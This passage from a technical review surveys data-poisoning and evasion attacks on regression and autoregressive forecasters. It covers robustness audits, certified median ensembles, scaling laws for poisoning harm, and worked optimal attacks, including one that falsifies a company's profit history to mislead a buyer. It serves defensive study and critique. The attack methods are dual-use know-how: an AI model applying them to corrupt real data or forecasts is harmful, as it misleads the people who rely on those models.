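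Proofs are much harder with many features. Moitra and Rohatgi showed that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, the worst-case time for an exact audit grows exponentially with the number of features. Their own lower bounds covered regressions with two or three features. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, avoid this by accepting a gap between the upper and lower bounds. Their algorithm, ACRE, calculates the sum of the individual influences exactly, then bounds the error from ignoring the denominator. This bound holds for any dataset but may be loose.

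### A worked audit

One of the studies they audited is the economist Luis Martínez's test of whether autocracies exaggerate their economic growth. It compares official output figures with satellite measurements of the brightness of each country's lights at night. The regression has 3,895 rows, one for each country and year, and 209 coefficients. The conclusion depends on one coefficient, which is positive if less democratic countries report more output for the same increase in light.

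AMIP reverses its sign by removing 136 rows, and the greedy method does so by removing 110. ACRE could certify only that the sign survives the removal of any 7 rows. The data has 8 rows for Montenegro. Removing all of them leaves Montenegro's coefficient undetermined, which makes ACRE's limit infinite even though that coefficient has little to do with the conclusion. Rubinstein and Hopkins wrote a second algorithm, OHARE, to avoid this problem. It first subtracts each country's averages from its rows, so that the country coefficients drop out. OHARE proves that reversing the sign takes at least 29 removals. The true minimum is therefore between 29 and 110 rows, or 0.7% to 2.8% of the data.

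The gap varies between studies. The table includes two regressions on a Mexican program of cash transfers to poor households, which also looked at spending by their better-off neighbors, and one on a lottery for health insurance in Oregon:

| Regression | Rows | Removed by AMIP | Removed by greedy method | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night lights | 3,895 | 136 | 110 | 29 |
| Cash transfers, ineligible households, first period | 4,543 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
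| Cash transfers, poor households, first period | 10,781 | 225 | 224 | 119 |
| Oregon, self-reported health not poor | 23,361 | 149 | 149 | 40 |

For the ineligible households, the bounds meet, so the answer is exactly 5 rows. For the poor households, the bounds were loose until Rubinstein and Hopkins put land ownership on a logarithmic scale. On the original scale, about 50 of more than 10,000 households accounted for over 80% of its variance.

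### Where the fragility comes from

Five rows out of 4,543 sounds alarming, but the cause may lie in the data more than in least squares. Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025), in *Robustness of OLS to sample removals*, prove that OLS coefficients barely move when an adversary removes a small share of the rows, provided that the rows are independent draws from one distribution without heavy tails. (They also require that no feature is nearly a combination of the others.) The largest shift in a given coefficient is then roughly proportional to

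$$\frac{k}{n}\log\frac{n}{k}$$

for $k$ removals from $n$ rows.

The cash-transfer data has heavy tails. The five rows that reverse the sign have an average consumption of 2,018 pesos, more than ten standard deviations above the overall mean of 219. The original estimate was not statistically significant, so its sign meant little. In the night-lights data, the problem is that rows from the same country tend to have correlated errors. The greedy method takes most of its rows from a few countries and from the first and last years.

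Azar and colleagues then repeated the audits with Huber regression. For ineligible households, the number of removals rose from 21 to 124 in the second period and from 26 to 162 in the third. For the night lights, it rose from 110 to 170. These counts come from the greedy method, so smaller sets may exist. Still, the improvement on the cash-transfer data makes sense because the rows removed there have extreme responses, which Huber regression can handle.

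Even in well-behaved data, where Azar and colleagues' theorem applies, removing a few rows can cancel a statistically significant result. As a table grows, the standard error also shrinks, so smaller estimates count as significant and smaller shifts can cancel them. Suppose 10,000 rows have one feature, and both the feature and the noise follow a standard normal distribution. The standard error is 0.01, so an estimate of 0.02 would normally count as significant. By their formula for the minimum shift that the worst-case removals cause, removing about 43 rows cancels it. With a million rows, an estimate of two standard errors disappears after about 280 removals, or 0.03% of the data. A tiny percentage in an audit may therefore reflect a weak effect in a large table rather than a problem with any row.

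### Removing rows and adding them

These audits describe an attacker who can only delete rows, or an accident that loses some. Deleting rows is a weaker power than adding them, because the effect of a deletion depends on the residual the row already has, while an attacker who adds a row chooses its residual. A table that withstands the loss of 100 rows can still fail if someone adds a single row with unrestricted values.

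However, a removal audit can also rule out some effects of rows that an attacker has already added. If at most $k$ rows are forged, removing them gives the honest table, so a proof that covers every removal of up to $k$ rows covers the honest table, even if the defender doesn't know which rows are forged. OHARE's result for the night lights therefore implies that if someone had added 28 or fewer forged rows to the table, the coefficient would have the same sign without them.

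This reasoning fails if the attacker replaced honest rows, because removing the forged rows doesn't restore the originals. It also doesn't cover rows that arrive after the audit.

### Taking the median of many models

Audits of this kind concern one coefficient of one fitted model. A defender who uses the model to predict may prefer a certificate, which is a proof that a particular prediction stays within stated limits if at most a given number of training rows change. TRIM's error bound does not provide this guarantee.

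Hammoudeh and Lowd get such certificates from the median's resistance to outliers:

1. Divide the training rows into separate groups, using a fixed rule that looks only at the contents of each row.
2. Train one model on each group.
3. For a new input, collect the models' predictions and report the median.

Each row belongs to one group, so adding or deleting a row affects only the model trained on that group. The rule that assigns rows to groups must ignore a row's position in the table, because otherwise one added row could move all the later ones into different groups. The certificate assumes that if a model's training data changes, the attacker can make it predict anything. It therefore works for any type of model, as long as training on the same rows always gives the same result.

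Suppose 9 of 11 models predict a price below a limit of \$300,000. The median is the sixth-lowest prediction, so it stays below the limit as long as 6 models do. An attacker who corrupts 3 of the 9 still leaves 6 below, but corrupting a fourth leaves only 5 and pushes the median over the limit. The prediction therefore stays below the limit with up to $9-6=3$ changed rows.

A "change" here means adding or deleting one row. Replacing a row counts as two changes, because the new row may fall into a different group from the old one. Three changes therefore cover three added rows but only one replaced row. To certify a lower limit as well, the defender repeats the count for predictions above that limit and takes the smaller of the two results.

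The assumption that one row can corrupt a whole model is very pessimistic. If the defender can show that each of the 9 models needs at least 2 changes before its prediction crosses the limit, the attacker needs $4\times 2=8$ changes, and the median tolerates 7. Hammoudeh and Lowd establish the 2-change minimum by retraining each model once for every row in its group, leaving that row out, and checking that the prediction stays below the limit each time. This check covers only deletions. They defend the restriction by saying that many attackers can add rows but not delete them, which makes sense if the defender's table already contains the added rows, for the same reason as with audits.

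### What the certificates cost

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested five regression datasets and one dataset of spam emails. They counted a prediction as certified only if the proof also showed that it would stay close to the true value, for example within 15% of a house's price or three years of a country's life expectancy. Their best ensemble let models share some rows and used the tighter count. On house prices in Ames, Iowa, and on life expectancy, it certified half of the predictions against the deletion of 1% of the training rows, or about 26 of 2,600. The result doesn't cover other changes to the data because the tighter count applies only to deletions.

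A simpler method did better against large attacks. It predicts the median response of the training rows nearest to the new input, and its proof covers added and deleted rows. On the Ames data it certified 30% of predictions against changes to 4% of the rows. It was less accurate overall, and for small attacks the ensembles certified up to 3.5 times as many predictions.

The ensembles get their certificates by training each model on less data. With $T$ models and the pessimistic count, the median can tolerate at most $(T-1)/2$ changes, even if every model agrees. Tolerating 26 changes takes at least 53 models, and if they split 2,600 rows between them, each gets about 49, far fewer than the 253 features in the Ames data. In the experiments, replacing one model trained on all the data with the largest number of groups reduced the share of accurate predictions by up to 28%. A defender with hundreds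 of thousands of rows can split them with much less harm to accuracy than one with a few thousand.

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin et al., 2024) presents another kind of certificate, which follows the training of a single model. At each step, the method calculates a range that contains every parameter value the attacker could have produced. Suppose the first step averages the gradients of 100 rows, after limiting each gradient to between −1 and 1. Replacing one row changes the average by at most 0.02, so with a step size of 0.1, the attacker can shift a coefficient by at most 0.002. In the next step, the honest rows' gradients are uncertain too, because they depend on that coefficient. The range therefore tends to widen during training, and after a long run it can be too wide to be useful. The method covers attackers who change features, responses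 or both, and the tests included data on energy consumption.

### How harm grows with the poisoning rate

A certificate bounds the effect of a given number of changed rows. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, study how the harm grows as that number rises. They wanted to explain why the harm in some language model training runs seemed to follow a non-integer power of the poisoning rate, but much of their theory concerns regression.

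For smooth problems and small rates, the harm grows with the square of the rate. Let $\theta_0$ minimize the clean loss, with curvature $H$ there, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on poisoned rows at the same point. At a poisoning rate $q$, training moves the parameters by some small $\delta$ until the combined gradient is zero. If $G$ is the curvature of the error on clean data, then

$$H\delta + q\,g \approx 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \delta \approx -q\,H^{-1}g,$$

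$$\text{excess error} \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta = \tfrac{q^2}{2}\,g^\top H^{-1}GH^{-1}g.$$

Doubling the poison doubles the shift in the parameters and quadruples the harm. This holds exactly in the earlier example, where rows at a distance $r$ above the line add $q^2r^2$ to the MSE on honest rows.

There is no term proportional to $q$ because the clean model is at the minimum of the error curve, where a small step in any direction barely raises the error. This is only approximately true on separate test data. The clean model is rarely the best possible fit to the test rows, so a small amount of poison can change the test error in proportion to $q$, and may even reduce it.

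The derivation also assumes that the attacker uses the same mix of poisoned rows at every rate. An attacker who redesigns the rows each time could do more harm, but if the values have limits, the square of the rate still caps it. In the model with one feature and values between 0 and 1, $p$ added rows move the coefficient by at most $p/B$. The MSE on the honest rows then rises by at most

$$\frac{B}{n}\left(\frac{p}{B}\right)^2=\frac{p^2}{nB}.$$

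With 1,000 honest rows and $B=333$, the cap is 0.0003 for 10 poisoned rows and 0.0012 for 20. With many features, the cap also depends on the direction in which the honest features vary least. If a table has almost as many features as rows, the cap may be too high to be useful.

### When the data has heavy tails

Halder and colleagues get different exponents for ridge regression when the honest data has heavy tails. In their model, the chance that a row's size exceeds $t$ is $t^{-s}$, so a smaller $s$ means more extreme rows. The defender truncates each row's contribution at a level $\tau$. Raising $\tau$ preserves more information from large honest rows but also lets poisoned rows contribute more. The attacker exploits this by shifting each poisoned response in proportion to $\tau$.

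The best level for the defender depends on how much data there is for each feature. If the ratio of features to rows stays fixed while the poisoning rate falls toward zero, each feature has only a few honest rows. Most features then receive no poison, but a single poisoned row can dominate the estimate for the feature it hits. The harm is

$$c_1\tau^{-s}+c_2\,q\,\tau^2,$$

and with the best choice of $\tau$ it is proportional to $q^{s/(s+2)}$. If the data for each feature becomes plentiful first, every feature receives some poison, diluted by many honest rows. The harm is then

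$$\bigl(c_3\tau^{-(s-1)}+c_4\,q\,\tau\bigr)^2,$$

which at its best is proportional to $q^{2-2/s}$. The answer depends on which limit comes first, because the two limits describe different situations. A rough test is whether there are enough poisoned rows to reach most of the features.

With $s=2$, the three cases compare as follows:

| Situation | Harm proportional to | Effect of doubling the poison | Effect of cutting the rate from 1% to 0.01% |
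|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth problem | $q^2$ | 4 times the harm | 10,000 times less harm |
| Heavy tails, plentiful data | $q$ | 2 times | 100 times less |
| Heavy tails, few rows per feature | $\sqrt q$ | 1.4 times | 10 times less |

A smaller exponent makes cleaning the data less effective. If the harm is proportional to the square root of the poisoning rate, removing 99% of the poison still leaves a tenth of the harm.

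Simulations by Halder and colleagues match both exponents, but the result covers only one attack, which shifts responses in one direction, and a defender who sets $\tau$ using the true poisoning rate. A better attack or a defender who doesn't know that rate could increase the harm. Each row in the model has only one nonzero feature, so a false row can distort only one coefficient. Halder and colleagues leave open what happens in ordinary tables, where one false row can affect all the coefficients at once.

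## Falsified inputs to a fixed autoregressive forecaster

An attacker who cannot reach the training data may still be able to falsify the recent values that a forecaster feeds into a trained model. Alfeld and colleagues (2016) derive the best way to do this when the attacker knows the model. This is evasion, although the title of their paper uses the term "data poisoning". In the follow-up, *Explicit Defense Actions Against Test-Set Attacks*, Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2017) use that term for changes to either the training data or the inputs of a trained model, which helps explain the earlier title.

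### The One Week example

The 2016 paper's running example is a forecaster who uses the values for Monday and Tuesday to predict Wednesday, Thursday and Friday. The model has order 2:

$$x_t = 0.5\,x_{t-1} - 0.6\,x_{t-2}.$$

If Monday's value is 1 and Tuesday's is 2, the forecast for Wednesday is 0.5 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.4. The forecaster then treats 0.4 as an observation and forecasts −1 for Thursday and −0.74 for Friday.

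Now suppose the attacker adds 1 to Tuesday's value. Wednesday's forecast rises by 0.5. Thursday's rises by half of that, 0.25, but falls by 0.6 because Tuesday's value also enters it directly, for a net change of −0.35. The same arithmetic gives the other effects:

| | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecast | 0.4 | −1 | −0.74 |
| Effect of adding 1 to Monday | −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.21 |
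| Effect of adding 1 to Tuesday | +0.5 | −0.35 | −0.475 |

The attacker needs the coefficients to build this table, but a forecaster who publishes forecasts may give them away. Someone who sees the three forecasts, and knows that Tuesday's value was 2 and that the model has order 2, can write down two equations:

$$-1 = 0.4\,\theta_1 + 2\,\theta_2, \qquad -0.74 = -1\,\theta_1 + 0.4\,\theta_2.$$

The only solution is $\theta_1 = 0.5$ and $\theta_2 = -0.6$, so assuming a white-box attacker is less extreme than it sounds for a linear model.

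### The best attack

Because the model is linear, the effects in the table scale with the size of each change and add up. Write $f$ for the honest forecasts, $\delta$ for the changes to the last $d$ values, and $J$ for the matrix whose columns are the effects of adding 1 to each value. The forecasts under attack are

$$f + J\delta, \qquad\text{here with}\quad J = \begin{bmatrix} -0.6 & 0.5 \\ -0.3 & -0.35 \\ 0.21 & -0.475 \end{bmatrix}.$$

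Alfeld and colleagues compute $J$ by multiplying matrices. They define a matrix $S$ that drops the oldest value from a window and appends the next forecast, then apply it once for each day of the forecast.

The attacker has a target $t$ for the whole series of forecasts, and a matrix $W$ that says how much each day matters. The attacker's loss is the weighted squared distance from the target:

$$(f+J\delta-t)^\top W (f+J\delta-t) = \delta^\top J^\top W J\,\delta + 2(f-t)^\top W J\,\delta + \text{constant}.$$

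This is quadratic in $\delta$. If the limits on $\delta$ are linear inequalities, the attacker's problem is a quadratic program, which standard software solves. The loss is convex, so any local minimum is also the global one. An attacker on a fixed linear forecaster can therefore find the best attack exactly, whereas gradient attacks on training data can end with one much weaker than the best.

The attacker can't reach some targets, whatever they report, because the forecasts must obey the model. Friday's forecast is always half of Thursday's minus 0.6 times Wednesday's. A target of 1, 10 and 10 breaks this rule, because 0.5 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 is 4.4, not 10. With equal weights on the three days, the closest achievable forecasts are about −1.1, 11.7 and 6.5. Even these would require reporting about −15.2 for Monday and −20.5 for Tuesday, instead of 1 and 2. They leave a loss of about 19.5, which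 Alfeld and colleagues call the attacker's "disappointment". The rule doesn't help a defender much, since forecasts from false inputs also obey it.

### Three kinds of limit

Real attackers could rarely report such values. Alfeld and colleagues describe three kinds of limit, with an example of each:

- **A budget for each time step.** A website uses its daily visits to forecast traffic. The attacker controls a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, which can add a certain number of false visits each day but cannot remove real ones.
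- **A total budget.** A trader in natural gas wants other traders to make bad forecasts. The trader has a store of gas and can use it to inflate past values, but only until the store runs out.
- **A cost that grows with the change.** A paper mill wants to influence a forecast of electricity use. It can run heaters to use more power or cut production to use less, and either costs money. Alfeld and colleagues approximate the cost as quadratic, which gives a formula for the best attack.

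The type of limit matters as much as its size. Suppose the One Week attacker cares only about Friday, and wants a forecast of 0 instead of −0.74:

| What the attacker can do | Change to Monday | Change to Tuesday | Friday's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | −0.74 |
| Move each value by up to 1, in either direction | +1 | −1 | −0.055 |
| Add up to 1 to each value | +1 | 0 | −0.53 |
| Add up to 2 in total | +2 | 0 | −0.32 |
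| Make any change, at a cost of 0.1 times its square | +0.42 | −0.95 | −0.20 |

Lowering Tuesday's value is the most effective way to raise Friday's forecast. An attacker who can only increase values has to raise Monday's instead, which has less than half the effect.

### Tests on synthetic series and gas prices

Alfeld and colleagues compared the optimal attack with two simpler ones. The random attacker tries 100 sets of changes and keeps the best. The greedy attacker finds the best change to the latest value, keeps it, then does the same for the value before it, and so on.

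The synthetic models had order 5 and forecast seven steps ahead, and the attacker could move each value by up to a third in either direction. In a test of four models with 1,000 random targets each, the greedy attack did better than the random attack on one model and worse on another. The optimal attack necessarily did best every time, but it was unclear whether its margin on these four models was large enough to matter. In a broader test of 1,000 models with one target each, the optimal attack did much better than the other two, and the greedy attack did slightly better than the random one.

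A more realistic test used an order-5 model, fitted to US natural gas prices from 2014, to forecast the next ten days. One attacker wanted spikes of 0.15 above the average price on the fifth and tenth days and average prices on the other days. Another wanted dips of the same size. Both could only add to past values, by at most 0.1 in total.

The attacker who wanted spikes came very close to the best achievable forecast. The attacker who wanted dips largely produced the second dip but not the first, although an attacker without limits could have produced both. Alfeld and colleagues attribute this to the limits, which is plausible because an attacker who can only add has fewer ways to push a forecast down.

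The printed day weights leave some doubt about this explanation. According to the text, the attackers care most about the days of the spikes or dips. But the formula, which counts days from 0, gives full weight only to days 0 and 9, the first and tenth days. Every other day gets a tenth of that, including the fifth, the target day for the first dip. If the experiment used these weights, the attacker had little reason to produce that dip. The other attacker succeeded with both spikes, which suggests that only the printed formula is wrong.

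The random and greedy attackers appear in a separate test on the gas data, which had 1,000 different targets and a budget for each time step, and allowed changes in both directions. The greedy attack was close to optimal even with a large budget, and became closer as the budget shrank. This makes sense because small changes barely interact. With a tiny budget, the best attack moves every value to its limit in a direction that does not depend on the other changes, so the greedy attacker finds it too.

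### Checking one day

A forecaster might be able to verify some inputs independently, for example by asking a third party for one day's price. The 2017 paper by Alfeld and colleagues calculates which day to check. The forecaster announces the choice, and the attacker then falsifies the other days, keeping the square root of the sum of squared changes to at most $c$.

The forecaster doesn't know what the attacker wants, but can prepare for an imaginary attacker who simply wants to move the forecasts as far as possible. No real attacker can move them further, and one whose target happened to be the most damaging forecast would move them just as far. Since the model is linear, the size of the shift does not depend on the true values. The largest possible sum of squared shifts is

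$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le c}\|J\delta\|^2 = c^2\,\sigma_{\max}(J)^2,$$

where $\sigma_{\max}(J)$ is the largest singular value of $J$, the most by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Checking a day sets its column of $J$ to zero. The forecaster calculates the result for each day and checks the one that leaves the smallest worst case.

In the paper's example, the forecaster predicts Friday's and Saturday's stock prices from Wednesday's and Thursday's, with coefficients of 1.5 for the previous day and −1 for the day before that. With $c=1$ and no check, the worst case is about 6.92. Checking Wednesday's price reduces it to 3.81 and checking Thursday's to 3.25, so Thursday's is the better one to check.

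Alfeld and colleagues then fitted order-5 models to about a month of prices from each of ten futures markets. The best day to check was always the latest one, which also had the largest coefficient in every model. Checking it reduced the worst-case loss by 78% for the Russian ruble, by more than 97% for silver, and by amounts in between for the other markets. Such large reductions are unsurprising for daily prices, because if a forecast is close to the latest price, an attacker can do little to change it once someone has verified that price.

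The results suggest two simple rules, checking the latest day or checking the day with the largest coefficient, but neither is reliable in general. Across 10,000 random models, the latest day was the best choice in about 49% and the day with the largest coefficient in about 55%. Both rules were wrong in about 24%. In the One Week example, Monday has the larger coefficient, but checking Tuesday leaves a lower worst case (0.49) than checking Monday (0.60). The two rules picked the same day in about 31% of models, and that day was nearly always the best choice (about 29% of all models).

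The defense assumes that a check is always accurate. It also assumes a limit on the attacker's total squared change, because this makes the calculation easy. If each value has its own limit instead, as in the botnet example, finding the worst case is much harder in general. But the worst case then occurs when every change is at one of its two limits, so with only five past values a forecaster could try all 32 combinations.

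### An attacker who acts step by step

The 2016 attacker sees all the recent values before changing any of them, like a company that rewrites its accounts. Chen and Zhu (2019), in *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment*, consider an attacker who has to act each day without knowing what comes next, and who changes the quantity being recorded instead of the record. For example, a paper mill that runs its heaters actually raises electricity use, and this may affect use on later days.

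At each step the attacker pushes the next value of the series by $u_t$. The goal is to keep the forecasts near a target while limiting the total cost of the pushes, $\lambda\sum_t u_t^2$. If the series follows a linear rule, this is a standard problem in control theory, the linear quadratic regulator. The solution works backward from the last forecast that matters. Write $V_t(z)$ for the lowest expected cost from step $t$ onward when the recent values are $z$. Then

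$$V_t(z) = (\text{forecast}-\text{target})^2 + \min_u\Bigl\{\lambda u^2 + \mathbb{E}\,V_{t+1}\bigl(Az + B(u+w)\bigr)\Bigr\}.$$

Here $A$ moves the series forward by one step, $B$ adds the push to the newest value, and $w$ is random noise. $V_t$ is zero after the last step. Each earlier $V_t$ is then a quadratic function, so the best push is linear in the recent values. The attacker can work out the whole policy in advance and apply it as the values arrive.

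Planning ahead can matter a great deal. Chen and Zhu simulated a series that swings around zero, with an attacker who wanted each next-step forecast to swing half as far. They compared the optimal attack with a greedy one that considers only its next forecast:

| Attack | Mean cost over 50 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 133.9 |
| Optimal | 11.5 |
| Greedy | 1,492 |

The greedy attacker did 11 times worse than one who did nothing, because it controls only the newest value. That value has a fairly small coefficient (0.41), and the attacker has to use it to cancel the effect of the two values before it (coefficients −0.29 and −0.68). Hitting every target exactly would take pushes that make the series grow by about 69% per step. The penalty on pushing slows this growth to about 22%, but the series still diverges.

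The greedy attack did much better in a test based on US economic growth. Chen and Zhu used a nonlinear model of quarterly gross national product, to which the exact solution does not apply. Their attacker instead plans five steps ahead, makes only the first push, then plans again. This reduced the mean cost from 6.87 to 3.03 (in units of 0.0001), while the greedy attack reduced it to 3.23.

The pushes in this test were unrealistic. In one run, the planning attacker added 5.9 percentage points to a single quarter's growth. Given the forecaster's coefficients, this raises the forecast for five quarters later by only about 0.23 points. The attack was worthwhile only because the simulation penalized pushes very lightly. Falsely reporting the same increase in growth would have the same effect on the forecast, and would presumably be much easier than changing the economy.

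Chen and Zhu also tested an attacker who knew neither the forecaster's model nor how the series behaved. This attacker watched for 17 steps, fitted linear models to both, and then attacked, refitting the models at each step. The mean cost was 4.20, compared with 1.43 for an attacker with full knowledge. Much of the difference came from a few erratic steps early in the attack, after which the forecasts settled near the target.

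### Neural forecasters

Researchers have studied attacks on forecasters less than attacks on classifiers, according to *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025), but recent work covers many kinds of neural network. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) considers falsified meter readings fed into large pretrained forecasters such as TimeGPT and TimesFM. These models are not linear, so attackers usually search for an attack using gradients and are no longer guaranteed to find the best one.

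An attacker can also choose when to falsify the input. At each step, the attack by Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues on forecasts of household electricity use calculates a prediction interval, a range that should contain the next value. It alters the input only when this interval is among the widest 10% or so of recent ones.

The team's main result is an error up to 2.42 times as high as under an earlier attack that altered a similar share of steps without selecting them, not 2.42 times the error of clean forecasts. The choice of steps explains part of the gap, perhaps most of it. The team describes wide intervals as a sign of high confidence, but a wide interval normally means that the model is unsure. The selective attack therefore targets steps where the forecasts are probably poor already, often at peaks in demand, and the team measures error only at those steps.

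The effect of the attack's size points the same way. These are the errors for the simplest gradient attack on the dataset that produced the 2.42 figure:

| Largest change to an input | Error, selected steps | Error, unselected attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.230 | 0.098 |
| 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.130 |
| 0.15 | 0.257 | 0.161 |

Tripling the size of the changes hardly affects the error at the selected steps. Extending the trend back to a change of zero suggests an error of roughly 0.22 at those steps with no attack, compared with about 0.07 for the other attack. This estimate is rough, and the study does not report the clean error at the selected steps, which would be needed to check it.

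A forecaster that predicts every hour from the last 96 hourly readings uses each reading in up to 96 forecasts. Most attacks on neural forecasters choose the best changes for each forecast separately, so they might need the 3 p.m. reading to be too high in one forecast and too low in the next. Someone who tampers with a meter can report only one value for 3 p.m. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) therefore requires each reading to have the same false value in every forecast that uses it. Its attack adds up the gradients from all those forecasts before changing the reading.

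They tested four neural networks and allowed changes of up to 10% to each reading. The table shows the average increase in MSE:

| Data | Best earlier attack | New attack | New attack, computed on a different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformers | 6.4% | 10.9% | 6.5% |
| Electricity consumption | 8.4% | 25.7% | 8.0% |
| Road traffic | 3.1% | 9.5% | 2.1% |

The earlier attacks were at a disadvantage because they gave conflicting values for each reading, and Su and colleagues made them consistent by picking one at random. One network, whose error rose by 55.6%, also accounts for much of the 25.7%, while the others' errors rose by 15% to 24%. These increases are modest for an attacker who can alter every reading. The method also uses later readings and the true outcomes to choose each change. An attacker working in real time would have neither and would probably do less damage.

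A real attacker may care more about avoiding detection than about keeping changes within a fixed percentage. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, Anand and Pappas (2026) let the attacker make any change that does not trigger the forecaster's detector. A stricter detector leaves less room for attacks but raises more false alarms, so the rate of false alarms that the forecaster will tolerate sets the limit on the attack. They studied a neural network that can exactly reproduce a noiseless autoregressive process. Further training on attacked inputs, paired with the true outcomes, reduced the network's error under attack by up to 10%.

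Anand and Pappas also found that an attacker needs no access to this network, because small changes to its input shift its output almost linearly. Attacks that exploited this caused at least 33% more error than a gradient attack that used the real network. But the gradient attack took small steps, so it may have been weak.

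## Falsified history from which an autoregressive model is learned

If a forecaster fits a new model to a falsified series, the false values change the coefficients and distort every later forecast. In 2019, after their two papers on fixed models, Alfeld and colleagues worked out how to plan such an attack. In their example, the owner of a company wants to sell it for as much as possible. The buyer forecasts the company's profits with an autoregressive model fitted to its past quarterly profits, so the owner wants that model to be optimistic.

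The seller may not need to forge anything to distort the history, and some of the ways to do it are legal. They could delay some sales until the next quarter, or make large purchases early, in a quarter that was already bad. Later quarters then look like a recovery, which the buyer may mistake for momentum.

### How one value enters several rows

The buyer slides a window along the series to build the training table. Alfeld and colleagues call this step the Hankel transformation, because a matrix whose entries repeat along each diagonal in this way is a Hankel matrix. With the series a, b, c, d, e, f and a model of order 2, the table is:

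| Response | Previous value | Value before that |
|---|---|---|
| f | e | d |
| e | d | c |
| d | c | b |
| c | b | a |

An attacker who changes c alters the response in one row and a feature in two others. In a model of order $d$, any value far enough from the ends of the series appears in $d+1$ rows.

In the earlier series 4, 2, 1, 0.5, raising the third value from 1 to 2 changes both the second row's response and the third row's feature. The coefficient rises from 0.5 to 13/24, or about 0.54. The higher response alone would raise it to 0.60, while the higher feature alone would lower it to 0.46. An attacker who accounted only for the change in the response would overestimate the effect by more than a factor of two.

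The overlap helps the forecaster in this example, but it also undermines defenses that work row by row. A series of 100 values gives a model of order 7 93 training rows, and each false value can enter 8 of them. Twelve false values, spaced eight apart, can reach every row. TRIM needs a large set of clean rows, and this attack would leave none. Certificates that count changed rows also become weaker. Replacing a row counts as two changes, so a certificate may have to tolerate 16 changes to cover one false value. A defender should therefore look for false values in the series itself, before building the table.

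### The gradient in two parts

The attacker picks a change $\delta_i$ for each value in the series and wants the learned coefficients $\theta$ to be close to a target. Alfeld and colleagues define the attacker's loss as half the squared distance, $\tfrac12\|\theta-\theta_{\text{target}}\|^2$. If $D$ is the training table, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\delta\,\text{loss} = (\theta-\theta_{\text{target}})^\top\ \underbrace{\frac{\partial\theta}{\partial D}}_{\text{learner}}\ \underbrace{\frac{\partial D}{\partial\delta}}_{\text{transformation}}.$$

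The learner's part describes how the coefficients change with each entry in the table, and is derived from the same stationarity conditions used for the attacks on single rows. The transformation's part is a matrix of zeros and ones that records where each value of the series appears in the table.

For the series 4, 2, 1, 0.5, the learner's part is:

| Row | Effect on θ of raising the response by 1 | Effect on θ of raising the feature by 1 |
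|---|---|---|
| 4 followed by 2 | +4/21 | −2/21 |
| 2 followed by 1 | +2/21 | −1/21 |
| 1 followed by 0.5 | +1/21 | −0.5/21 |

These are rates of change, so they are accurate only for small changes. The transformation can place one value in several entries, so the effects of those entries are added. The second value is the response in the first row and the feature in the second, so its effect is 4/21 − 1/21 = 3/21. The effects of the four values are −2/21, 3/21, 1.5/21 and 1/21. To raise the coefficient, the attacker would lower the first value and raise the others, the second most of all.

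The attacker starts from small random changes and follows the gradient, refitting the model at each step, as in the attacks on single rows. After each step, a projection replaces the changes with the nearest set within the budget. Alfeld and colleagues limit the size of the changes, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. If the changes have a size of 2 and the budget is 0.5, the projection divides each change by four.

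Other limits need other projections. A seller who can only move profit between quarters has to keep the total the same, which they can do by subtracting the average change from every change. The table compares this seller with less restricted attackers. Each has a budget of 1, and those who change all four values take a single step along the gradient:

| Attack | Reported series | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
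| None | 4, 2, 1, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Change the third value only | 4, 2, 2, 0.5 | 0.542 |
| Change all four values | 3.50, 2.74, 1.37, 0.75 | 0.664 |
| Change all four, keeping the total the same | 3.21, 2.59, 1.17, 0.53 | 0.651 |

Having to keep the total the same limits the seller very little in this example. Profits really halve every quarter, but the buyer learns a model in which they fall by about 35% every quarter.

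### Attacks through other preprocessing

If the defender prepares the data differently, only the derivative of the transformation changes. A defender fitting a curve, for example, may add the square and cube of a feature as extra columns. Raising the feature from 2 to 2.1 then raises its square from 4 to 4.41 and its cube from 8 to 9.26, and the attacker cannot choose these values separately. If the preparation has several steps, the attacker multiplies their derivatives. For example, applying a sliding window and then adding a column of ones gives an autoregressive model with a constant.

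This requires the attacker to know every step, and each step must have a derivative. A filter that deletes suspicious values would make the second requirement hard to meet, because a tiny change can determine whether the filter deletes a value.

The advance in Alfeld and colleagues' method is that the attacker alters the data before the defender transforms it. They present the method as the first training-time attack on linear regression to alter features and responses together, but the main attack in Jagielski and colleagues' 2018 paper optimizes both. Alfeld and colleagues write that Jagielski and colleagues leave the response fixed, which is true only of the baseline in that paper.

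### What the experiment found

Alfeld and colleagues tested the attack on 100 synthetic series of 100 values. Each series came from a random order-7 model that was stationary, meaning its series neither drift nor explode. They fitted a model to each series, then drew 150 targets for the attacker, 50 at each of three distances from the fitted coefficients.

The budgets ranged from 0.25 to 2. These are small relative to the random noise added at each step, which had a standard deviation of 1. Spread evenly over 100 values, a budget of 0.25 changes each value by 0.025.

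The results appear as the attacker's average loss. Doubling the loss and taking the square root gives a rough distance from the target, shown here in brackets:

| Budget | Target 1.294 away | Target 1.399 away | Target 1.514 away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.393 (0.89) | 0.573 (1.07) | 0.722 (1.20) |
| 0.5 | 0.369 (0.86) | 0.545 (1.04) | 0.693 (1.18) |
| 1 | 0.333 (0.82) | 0.502 (1.00) | 0.646 (1.14) |
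| 2 | 0.294 (0.77) | 0.446 (0.94) | 0.580 (1.08) |

With the smallest budget, the model ended about 0.89 from the target, only about 0.4 closer than its starting distance of 1.294. Alfeld and colleagues conclude that the model shifted by about 0.9 because they subtract the loss of 0.393 from the starting distance, but the loss is half a squared distance and can't be subtracted from a distance.

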